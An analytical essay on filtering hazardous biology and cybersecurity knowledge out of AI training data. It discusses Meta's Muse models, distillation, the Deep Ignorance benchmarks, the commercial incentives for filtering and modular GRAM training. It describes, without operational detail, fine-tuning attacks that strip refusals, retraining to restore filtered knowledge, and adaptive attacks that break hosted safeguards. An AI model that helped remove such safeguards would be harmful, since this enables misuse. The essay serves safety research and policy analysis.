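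The scores don't rule out a narrower filter that leaves in the textbook virology that WMDP-Bio mostly tests. Such a filter might be valuable, but outsiders can't detect it with a public test, because a test that revealed the missing knowledge would itself be hazardous. They have to rely on what the developer discloses.

Disclosure has been poor in other areas of safety too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observed in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. They write that the companies may have judged their models safe, but "we can only take their word for it". Claims about data filtering are arguably even harder to check, because an outside laboratory can download a model and repeat a safety evaluation but cannot inspect training data that the developer has kept private.

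European law may not close this gap. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. A small open-weight model could therefore face fewer requirements than a closed one, even though its developer can't correct a mistake after release.

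### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 for use on personal computers. Its model card describes the training data only as publicly available material, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products. According to NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, the names and sizes of the datasets and the methods of collection and labelling are undisclosed.

The card lists three safety measures that Meta took during training: examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and synthetic data that teaches the model to handle personal information carefully. All three shape the model's behaviour, and the card doesn't describe any as removing knowledge. These measures are a fragile basis for safety in a model of this size. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory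 as the practical minimum for fine-tuning the model with LoRA. Someone could rent such a processor for a few dollars an hour.

Meta justified releasing Glimmer mainly by its limited capability. The model is generally weaker than Muse Spark, so it falls outside Meta's definition of frontier AI. Meta still assessed it and rated its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The company found Glimmer roughly level with other models of its size and below larger open-weight models, and judged it unlikely to "materially enable new threats".

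OpenAI made the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, but supported it with malicious fine-tuning. Glimmer's card reports no comparable attack on Glimmer.

### How distillation can carry knowledge past a filter

Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distillation, on the outputs of Muse Spark, so Glimmer's knowledge depends partly on Muse Spark's. The earlier experiments on filtering mostly avoided this complication. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, Meta also trained Glimmer on longer texts and data for AI agents, then fine-tuned it with more distillation and reinforcement learning.

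Meta says that it filtered the pretraining data for Muse Spark, Glimmer's teacher model. That should have left Glimmer with less to learn from Muse Spark's outputs, but Glimmer still scored 86.5% on WMDP-Bio, which shows that it learned a lot of biology. This knowledge could have come from Muse Spark's outputs, if the filter was narrow, or from the other data that Meta used.

A student model learns a hazardous fact from its teacher only if the teacher can produce that fact and the developer trains the student on an output that contains it. An unfiltered teacher that writes only code will reveal little about viruses. A filtered teacher is safer, but if it has a search tool, it can still copy information the filter removed from a web page into its answer. A developer therefore needs to check both the teacher's training data and the outputs used to train the student.

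Even a small amount of hazardous text in a teacher model's outputs could weaken the effect of filtering. If a developer trains a student on 10 billion tokens of those outputs, and one token in 10,000 comes from text on the hazardous subject, the student sees a million tokens on that subject. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to undo document filtering in their largest model. The comparison is rough, because they used the papers for concentrated fine-tuning and measured only how well the model predicted medical prose. But it suggests that a developer who carefully filters the web text but not the teacher's outputs could lose much of the benefit.

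Screening the teacher's outputs may not be enough when the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as well as from the text. If the teacher writes the wrong name for a reagent but gives the right one a probability of 30%, the student learns that the right one is plausible. A classifier run only on the finished text would miss this. Choosing a teacher that lacks the knowledge avoids the problem, and Lee and colleagues' experiments with unlearning suggest that this can work.

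This is easier for Meta, which built both models, than for a developer that distills a competitor's model. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of a closed-weight model, so they can't tell what it might pass on. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that American policy should protect distillation because people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". His argument is about competition, and he may be right, but distillation can undo data filtering when a developer that left out hazardous text uses a model whose developer kept it. The process can also repeat, since Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses.

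### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released them about nine weeks later, on 15 October 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token.

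In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta justifies the release on safety grounds by saying that it gave the model additional safety post-training, because open weights carry their own risks, and found that the model met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. Meta promised a full evaluation report later. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, explains that the extra training is meant to help the model remain safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services.

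Extra post-training helps, particularly for people who use the model as published, but fine-tuning has repeatedly removed this kind of protection from other open-weight models. The threshold result would be more reassuring if it held for a copy that Meta had trained not to refuse, which is how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The announcement doesn't say whether Meta tried this.

Shortly before the release, Meta also launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. According to TechCentral.ie, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

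Data filtering might still protect Muse Spark Open. Meta attributed the original Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered pretraining data, safety post-training and guardrails around the model. If version 1.2 inherited the filtered data, the resulting gaps in its knowledge would be the only one of these protections left after someone downloaded the model and removed its refusals. Meta's announcement mentions the post-training but not the filtering.

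## What capability filtered releases give up

A model trained on filtered data loses the hazardous knowledge that the filter is meant to remove. It may also lose closely related harmless knowledge, such as how vaccines work, and some general ability, because it has less text to learn from. Researchers have measured general ability reasonably well in small models, but they have measured hazardous knowledge only through proxy tests and have hardly measured knowledge of advanced but harmless biology.

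### The hazardous knowledge itself

Much of the hazardous knowledge that a filtered model lacks also has legitimate scientific uses. One of the six question categories in WMDP-Bio covers viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy and some vaccines. Another covers reverse genetics, in which scientists rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, often to find out what a gene does or to make a vaccine. A model that scores no better than guessing on these questions is less useful to gene therapy laboratories as well as to attackers.

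Nobody seems to have measured how much this would matter to such laboratories. They could work around it by paying for a hosted model, fine-tuning the open one on their own papers, or putting the papers in the prompt, since the filtered Deep Ignorance models answered well once they had the relevant abstract. An attacker with the same expertise can do most of this too.

OpenAI halved the biology data used to pretrain gpt-oss, but the model probably lost little biology knowledge, since it did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

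### Harmless biology close to the boundary

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that contained two terms from its blocklist. A random sample of the list that O'Brien and colleagues published includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "memory B cells", the HIV drug elvitegravir, and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme labs use to copy DNA. An ordinary paper about treating HIV or testing a vaccine could easily contain two such terms.

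The more selective weak filter also removed material that a drug developer would want. The samples include an article on why the immune system attacks transplanted lungs, a question about errors in single-cell sequencing data, an answer on how proteins change as prostate cancer progresses, and another on modifying amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria. These few documents don't show how often such mistakes happen. A model may also still learn the facts in a removed article if textbooks or other papers repeat them.

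To check for damage to harmless biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 topics. They left out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable, since a lower virology score could mean either that the filter was working or that it was removing too much. But the remaining questions cover only what students learn, and the filter is more likely to damage specialist knowledge. The researchers report the biology results in a bar chart without exact scores and describe the effects on general ability as minor.

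A more precise filter would spare more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in one model by raising the classifier's threshold from about 1% to 50%, which removed only 2.02% of the annealing documents. *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that the research group EleutherAI published with its models, lists this model's scores as 38.0% on the harder WMDP-Bio questions and 29.4% on the cloze version. On average, the weaker filter reduced scores about three fifths as much as the strong filter did, while removing roughly a ninth as many web documents. A developer with many customers in medicine might prefer the weaker filter, although it leaves an attacker more to build on. Developers of protein models hardly face this choice, since their filters barely affected other proteins.

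### General ability in the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues say that developers will adopt filtering widely only if it has a minimal effect on unrelated knowledge. They measured that effect with four standard tests: MMLU; PIQA, which covers common sense about physical objects; LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage; and HellaSwag, in which it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

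| Filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| Classifier in both phases, 50% threshold | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% | 55.8% |

The strong filter lowered the average by about half a point, and two of the other filters raised it. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering caused no apparent net loss outside biology.

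The increases are probably not real improvements, because they come mostly from LAMBADA, on which these models' scores vary widely. The unfiltered model scored 63.0% before the annealing phase and 47.1% after it. O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9% for what appears to be the same model in another experiment. Without LAMBADA, all five averages fall between 58.3% and 59.2%.

MMLU is more of a concern, because every filtered model in the table scored below the unfiltered one, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Part of this drop may come from losing the biology knowledge that the filter was supposed to remove, since four of the 57 topics are biological. But if all topics counted equally, scores in those four would have to fall by about 24 points each to explain the strong filter's whole loss. O'Brien and colleagues also tested MMLU without the four topics, but again show the results only in a chart. The table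 has only one model for each filter, so chance differences between training runs could explain a gap of this size, though a real loss of about a point is also possible.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model can lower benchmark scores more than the filter does. According to EleutherAI, the strongly filtered model with circuit breaking scored 39.5% on MMLU and 48.0% on HellaSwag, 5.5 and 7.7 points below the unfiltered model. Adding latent adversarial training as well raised the scores to 42.1% and 56.2%. Developers who combine these defences should therefore measure their combined side effects, even if the filter alone seems harmless.

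### What these tests miss about a scientist's work

The Deep Ignorance models were too weak to show how much less useful filtering would make a model to a working virologist. The unfiltered model scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and no test can detect the loss of a skill that a model never had. The models also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a typical paper in the WMDP-Bio forget set would not fit. Those papers average about 6,200 tokens, judging by the size of the retraining attack. EleutherAI adds that the models often repeat themselves, which rules out asking one to plan an experiment.

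Multiple-choice questions also differ from the problems researchers work on. A virologist might need to explain why a cell culture died or decide which of two conflicting papers to believe. A drug developer might ask which of several compounds to test next and what side effects to expect. These problems don't come with four answer choices, and each requires combining many facts.

A small loss of knowledge could therefore harm such work more than it lowers a test score. Suppose a task requires ten separate facts, and filtering has removed one in twenty of the relevant facts at random. Scores on a quiz about single facts would drop by about five points, but the model would have all ten facts for only about 60% of the tasks, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. The effect on real tasks is smaller, because a capable model can look up a missing fact or work around it.

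Averages also hide narrow losses. If a filter lowered a model's score on MMLU's virology topic by 20 points, a virologist would notice immediately, but the model's average over 57 equally weighted topics would fall by about a third of a point. That is less than the variation between the models in the table.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. A better experiment would be to train two capable models that differ only in the filter, then have scientists use both for their ordinary work without knowing which is which. This would be expensive, since even the study's pretraining runs for 6.9-billion-parameter models required a $476,000 computing contract.

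### Whether discarding data costs more as compute grows

The Deep Ignorance results might also understate the loss of capability because the models trained on most of their text only once. A developer with far more computing power may run out of fresh text, and then the documents it discards are harder to replace.

The best evidence for this concern comes from research on quality filters, which developers rely on heavily to remove badly written or repetitive pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether these filters are still worthwhile when compute is plentiful. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of the smallest sample. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. The strictest filter produces the kind of web data that O'Brien and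 colleagues used to train their models. Mohri and colleagues then trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the data many times, and compared how well the models predicted other text.

With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. This is likely because a model learns less each time it rereads the same good text, while poor text still contains something new. The models even benefited from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better when trained on real text plus twice as much shuffled text than on the real text alone.

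Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would become better than training on RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, once compute reaches around 10^30 calculations. That is about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest current pretraining runs. They also cite a forecast of 10^29 for 2030, so on these figures quality filters will remain useful for years. The estimate is uncertain because the largest sample they tested had 10 billion tokens, or one part in 24,000 of the archive.

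Part of this argument applies to safety filters. The harmless documents that a biology filter removes by mistake would have taught the model something, and they may be more useful than the average web page because so many are scientific papers. A developer that is short of text can replace them only by repeating the text that remains. According to earlier research that Mohri and colleagues cite, repetition helps less after about four passes.

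But a safety filter removes much less text. Suppose a developer has planned four passes through its data and wants to keep the total amount of training the same. If all documents are equally long, removing 8.42% of them, as the strong filter did with the web text, would require about 4.4 passes, and removing 0.94% would require about 4.04. This extra repetition seems small even when text is scarce, and a more accurate classifier would reduce it.

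Quality filters and biosecurity filters also have different aims. Mohri and colleagues argue that large models can extract useful information from text that developers discard as worthless. A biosecurity filter removes text because people could misuse the information in it, so finding that a model would have learned from that text is no reason to put it back. Mohri and colleagues also measured average performance on general web and educational text, which can't show how much a model knows about a single small subject.

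The results from Mohri and colleagues may be more worrying for the safeguard than for the model's general ability. If large models can learn from scrambled documents, they may also learn from fragments of hazardous text that a filter misses, though the researchers did not test this.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

A biology filter can leave most of a model's users unaffected, because few of them need advanced virology. Filtering out software knowledge would affect many more, because coding is one of the main things customers pay AI companies for. Riley, for example, describes Muse Spark Open as a model for coding and agent work. The knowledge a model needs to write software well also overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to attack software.

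Suppose a programmer asks a model to check some code that copies a user's input into memory without checking its length. To fix the bug, the model has to recognise that an overlong input could overwrite adjacent memory. An attacker needs to know this too, but must also write an input that exploits the bug, deliver it to the target and avoid detection. A filter could remove some of the text explaining those steps, but security teams study the same text to test their own systems, and a model that is very good at programming might work out the missing steps itself.

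The boundary would be even harder to draw in cybersecurity than in biology. The programmer's question about protecting software, which the biology filter removed by mistake, would be a difficult case. Software companies disguise their code to protect their products, but criminals also disguise malicious code to get it past security tools.

A cybersecurity filter would also miss much of the ability that hacking requires. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for hacking, the model failed mostly because it managed time and tools poorly. Developers try to improve these general skills in every coding agent, and do much of that work after pretraining. Removing documents about attacks would do little to prevent a model from learning to plan, run a program, read the error message and try again.

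A developer that went further and removed large amounts of code would probably damage its product. It would also lose useful training text, since the research on repeated data that Mohri and colleagues cite found that adding code helps when other text is scarce.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues didn't try to filter out cybersecurity text. They trained their classifier with WMDP's cybersecurity documents as examples of text to keep. The small losses they found are therefore almost no evidence of how much capability a model would lose if cybersecurity text were filtered out.

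### Compared with holding back the best model

Many developers already give up more capability than a biology filter would remove, by publishing smaller or older models and keeping their strongest ones closed. Meta, for example, released Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary.

The size of this sacrifice is hard to estimate. The estimates that put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones date from 2024, and the newer accounts from RAND and Moonshot conflict. Only part of any gap is a choice, because a company may already be publishing the best model it has.

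A rough calculation can still put the two losses on the same scale. Mohri and colleagues cite figures of about 5 × 10^26 calculations for the largest training runs at present and 10^29 in 2030. If the first figure describes 2025, these imply that training compute will grow nearly threefold a year. On that trend, a model six to twelve months behind has had 1.7 to 2.9 times less compute. Of the filters O'Brien and colleagues tested, the one that used the most compute added 0.83% to the compute for training. The comparison is crude because newer models also benefit from better methods and data, but the difference is so large that filtering would still look like a much smaller loss.

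Publishing a smaller model is also an inefficient way to remove hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested other companies' open models on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 46.3%, and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion) scored 38.1%, about 8 points lower. The three main filters lowered the 6.9-billion-parameter model's score by about 10 to 12 points. Llama and Gemma differ in more than size, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a smaller model usually loses ability in every subject, while the filtered models lost little outside biology.

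For most people, a strong model that knows little virology would be more useful than a weaker model with no deliberate gaps, though a virologist might prefer the weaker one. If developers were keeping the stronger model closed mainly because they worried about biological weapons, a filter that demonstrably worked could lead them to release it. The filter would make no difference if they were worried about hacking or wanted to keep their best work from competitors.

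## Whether removing capabilities pays only for open-weight developers

Filtering also costs a developer the revenue it could have earned from the missing knowledge, and that amount depends on how it distributes the model. One could therefore argue that removing capabilities makes commercial sense mainly for developers who publish their weights.

A closed-weight developer can give some customers capabilities that it withholds from others. It can charge a vaccine company for answers about viral vectors and block the same questions from an unknown account. Anthropic does something similar in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), it restricts its Mythos 5 model, reportedly the best at cyber tasks at the time, to a small number of enterprises in a programme called Glasswing. The programme helps makers of critical infrastructure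 find and patch flaws in their software. If Anthropic had filtered hacking knowledge out of the training data, the model would have been much less useful to them.

An open-weight developer gives everyone the same files. It can't charge a vaccine company extra for hazardous knowledge or turn an attacker away, so it gives up little revenue by removing that knowledge. Removal also improves safety more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, because classifiers and account bans don't work on downloaded copies.

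Open-weight developers earn some money from their models. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the model's licence requires a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to have a commercial agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model. Meta can therefore charge large cloud companies, but the condition doesn't cover a drug company that runs the model only for its own scientists. DeepSeek's more permissive licences let even large cloud companies sell access to its models without such an agreement.

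### An illustration in arbitrary units

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They cover only one hazardous subject and the legitimate work that draws on it.

Suppose the knowledge is worth 100 to a closed-weight developer. The developer loses 10 because its classifiers block some paying customers, spends 20 on classifiers, vetting and monitoring, and expects the misuse that gets through to cause 10 of harm. An open-weight developer captures only 10 of the value, spends nothing on safeguards, and expects its release to cause 60 of harm. Filtering costs either developer 5, which includes running the filter and losing some harmless knowledge. It removes both the income from the knowledge and the harm.

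| | Closed weights | Open weights, developer bears all the harm | Open weights, developer bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value captured | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Over-blocking | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected harm borne by the developer | −10 | −60 | −6 |
| Result without filtering | 60 | −50 | 4 |
| Result with filtering | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The first two columns of figures support the commercial argument. The closed-weight developer does far better by keeping the knowledge and guarding it, while the open-weight developer does better by filtering it out.

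The result reverses for the open-weight developer in the last column. If somebody used a published model to start an epidemic, the victims would suffer most of the harm. The developer might face lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, but these would probably be a small part of the total. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm gains 4 by releasing the unfiltered model and loses 5 by filtering, so it has no commercial reason to filter, even though other people bear the remaining 54 units of harm.

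The break-even point is easy to find. If the developer bears a share *s* of the harm, filtering wins when

10 − 60*s* < −5

which means that *s* must be greater than one quarter. The commercial argument therefore needs an additional premise, that open-weight developers pay for a substantial part of the damage their models do. A developer may also filter because it cares about the victims, but then its motive isn't commercial.

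For the closed-weight developer, the result depends mostly on how much the knowledge is worth. If the other costs stay the same, filtering becomes the better choice once that value falls below 35. Many laboratories would pay for help with viral vectors, but hardly any legitimate customer needs instructions for spreading a pathogen. A closed-weight developer could therefore sensibly keep knowledge about viral vectors and remove knowledge about spreading pathogens.

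### Closed-weight developers that filter anyway

At least two companies have filtered data for closed-weight models. OpenAI used filters for GPT-4o and reused them for gpt-oss. Meta listed filtering among the safeguards of Muse Spark, which launched in April 2026 only as a closed model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes protections that start with "filtering the data the model learns from", and commits the company to the same standards for open and closed releases.

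Meta's fuller *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published later that month, makes the filter look less important. Its chapter on chemical and biological mitigations covers refusals, resistance to attacks on those refusals, measures against persistent misuse, and monitoring of users. The chapter doesn't mention data filtering, although Meta says it has not described every mitigation.

The test results also suggest that any filter was narrow. A version of Muse Spark with most of its refusals removed scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, and the model scored well above the expert baseline on SecureBio's virology test. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model should count as "high risk" for chemical and biological threats. Meta had a commercial reason not to filter biology broadly, because health is one of the main uses it advertises. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it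 worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data for health questions.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). This shows that a company with a closed-weight business thought the method worth testing, but not that Anthropic filters the data for the models it sells.

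A closed-weight developer may have several reasons to filter. Removing the narrowest hazardous material would lose it almost no revenue, as in the example above. Hosted safeguards also fail sometimes. In Meta's tests, an automated attacker that adapted over several messages got Muse Spark to break the company's content rules 44.6% of the time. Those tests covered disallowed requests in general, so they don't show how often somebody could extract biological information, but they show why a company might want to leave out the most dangerous details. Filtering would also limit the damage if somebody stole the weights. A company that may publish a later version has a reason to filter from the start, since it can't easily remove the knowledge afterwards.

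Meta's plans illustrate the last reason. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says the company could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, reached the high-risk threshold in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Meta later published the weights of the next version, 1.2, which made any earlier filtering more valuable.

### How much dual-use knowledge closed-weight developers sell

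The commercial argument also assumes that closed-weight developers sell dual-use knowledge mainly to legitimate customers. Meta's refusal tests complicate that assumption. In two of its tests, SecureBio had marked the questions it thought a model should refuse, which were 63 of the 101 text questions in the virology test and 87 of the 100 in a test about human pathogens. Meta put the marked questions to several systems.

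| System | Refused marked virology questions | Refused marked pathogen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, which runs on Muse Spark | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's and Google's models answered nearly all of these questions, so the companies were offering the knowledge fairly freely, at least in the form the tests used. They may have relied on monitoring to catch misuse, and refusal rates don't measure that. Meta's assistant refused most of the questions, so Meta got little benefit from the knowledge but still took on the risk of keeping it in the model.

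Meta may later want to sell access to the capabilities that filtering would remove. It says it may explore programmes to offer them to researchers, with different levels of access for verified developers. That makes the underlying knowledge worth keeping even if it earns nothing now, because after filtering Meta would have to train another model to offer them.

These models are several months old, and the companies may have changed their policies since. But the results weaken the idea that closed-weight developers, unlike open-weight ones, profit from dual-use knowledge by vetting their customers. Of the examples here, Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos fits this idea best, and it concerns cybersecurity, where companies have an obvious need to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

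### Competition from unfiltered open models

A developer's decision also depends on what other developers have already published. Meta tested this indirectly by comparing Muse Spark with three unnamed leading open-weight models on 16 tasks, which covered obstacles that might stop somebody from acquiring, producing or releasing a biological agent. Muse Spark earned at least half of the available points on 8 tasks, and the strongest open-weight model did so on 9. Meta considers answers that score this high possibly enabling.

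A difference of one task means little, particularly since Meta's experts disagreed about how to score some answers. Still, an open-weight model was about as capable on these tasks as Muse Spark, which Meta considered too risky to offer without safeguards. Even if Meta had removed the relevant knowledge from Muse Spark, an attacker could have downloaded the open-weight model instead.

In the illustration, suppose unfiltered rivals reduce the added harm from a new release from 60 to 12, because most attackers could already get what they need. If the developer still captures 10 of value, releasing without a filter gives −2, which is better than the −5 from filtering, even for a developer that bears all of the added harm. Filtering is the better choice only if the unfiltered release would add more than 15 of harm. Greenblatt pointed out this weakness of marginal-risk reasoning for gpt-oss. If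 all developers filtered, each could prevent more harm.

Rivals also reduce the commercial reward for filtering. A security company choosing between two free models may pick the unfiltered one, and a developer that filters can't stop its users from switching. The open-weight developer with the strongest model in a dangerous field has the best reason to filter, because nobody else has yet released a model as capable in that field.

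Moonshot took roughly this position in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about hacking and vulnerability research from the data for a middle stage of training and from its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming material.

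The filtered model succeeded 81.0% of the time on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are right, the filtered model failed twice as often but still outperformed its predecessor. Anyone who downloaded the new weights would therefore have a better hacking tool than before, though a weaker one than Moonshot could have released.

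How much the restriction achieved depends on the comparison. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found that the original Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models in cybersecurity. Moonshot could therefore improve on K3 and still stay behind the closed frontier, but its self-imposed limit rises as that frontier advances.

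Developers may also benefit from the publicity. News outlets correctly reported that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability, but their reports gave little idea of how much ability remains. If customers and governments reward the announcement rather than the measured effect, a developer can get most of the benefit from a weak filter.

Moonshot also gave up some ability in its hosted service. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was already available through that service before the planned publication of the weights on 4 November. Moonshot could have hosted an unrestricted version for vetted security companies, where its own safeguards would apply. A company using ordinary filtering has to train and maintain two models to do this, at least from the stage where the data differ.

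### Modular training

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, developed a cheaper way to produce both versions. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), confines knowledge of each hazardous subject to a small part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer can offer the full model to vetted users and the reduced one to everyone else, or release the reduced one as open weights.

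Training works as follows:

1. The developer labels the training text by subject. Harmless text forms the core data, and each hazardous subject gets its own label.
2. In every layer of the model, the developer adds small modules beside the main processing block, one for each hazardous subject.
3. When the model trains on core text, the program uses the main block and updates the shared weights. In some of these batches, it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the model learns to handle harmless subjects with or without the modules.
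4. When the model trains on virology, the program uses the main block and the virology module together. It always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The modules for other subjects stay off.
5. After training, the developer keeps the modules that a group of users may have and deletes the others.

If *h* is the information entering one of these blocks, the output is

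output = E(core)(*h*) + *m*₁E₁(*h*) + *m*₂E₂(*h*) + …

where each E is a block or module, and each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. With four modules, there are 16 possible combinations. Because the labels determine which module learns from a document, the virology module gradually accumulates most of what the model learns about virology.

The researchers first tried GRAM on a 26-million-parameter model trained on two million synthetic children's stories, treating four story topics as if they were hazardous. They compared methods by a compute ratio, which works like Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. A model with a ratio of 1 predicts text on a topic as well as a model trained on all the data.

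| Method | Ordinary topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with added LoRA weights | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores were very close to those of filtering in every column, while a little retraining almost completely reversed the effect of the unlearning method. The scores for removed topics are fairly high even with filtering, presumably because a model can predict much of a story about aliens after training on other children's stories.

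A more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on the subjects the developer kept and on those it removed.

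GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, so the filter treated the unlabelled hazardous text as harmless and let it into the training data. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. GRAM uses unlabelled text to train all its modules, and the researchers suspect that a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from an unlabelled virology paper. This could be an advantage on web data, where no classifier finds all the hazardous text. However, the experiment tested only missing labels, and wrong labels might cause different problems.

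### What modular training saves, and how far it scales

The reported saving in training compute is fivefold because the researchers compared one GRAM run with five filtered runs: one with no hazardous subject and one for each of the four subjects. The saving depends on how many versions a developer needs, so a company that wants one full model and one reduced model would save about half. A developer that only publishes weights and has no vetted customers needs a single filtered model, so GRAM would not reduce its training compute.

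Modular training is therefore most useful to companies such as Meta and Moonshot, which host models and also publish weights. They could remove dual-use knowledge from the public release and still earn income from it through their hosted models. In the illustration, such a company could earn 60 from the hosted model and pay about 5 for the reduced public one.

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the subjects the developer kept. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject.

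The evidence is thinner at the top of this range. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and GRAM's result for retained virology at 5 billion didn't fit the trend, which they attribute to their training settings. The largest model is also far smaller than Muse Spark Open, and they don't claim to know whether the trend continues.

Resistance to retraining also appeared to improve with model size, but partly because of the test's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens from each removed subject, regardless of the size of the model and its training data. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that more data would partly restore the missing knowledge.

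GRAM has another weakness when the developer intends to publish the reduced model. In the 800-million-parameter test, half of the batches on hazardous subjects also updated the shared weights, so the published part of the model was trained on some hazardous text. A filtered model trains only on the hazardous text that the filter missed. The short retraining tests showed little difference between the two, but a longer attack might show a larger one.

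A developer can avoid this more simply by training a filtered model, publishing it, and then using LoRA to teach a private copy the hazardous subjects. Roland and colleagues tested this approach, and in the realistic experiment it did about as well as GRAM for the same compute. It did worse when they combined the additions for several subjects, and it may not work as well when there is a lot of hazardous text to learn. But it may be good enough for a company that wants one public model and one private one, and the public model would never have trained on text the developer had labelled hazardous.

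Either approach creates something small and valuable that has to be kept secret. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-parameter model had 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the shared weights were public, someone who stole the virology module could probably reattach it and recover the full model's knowledge of virology. The module might work less well with a public version that had been trained further.

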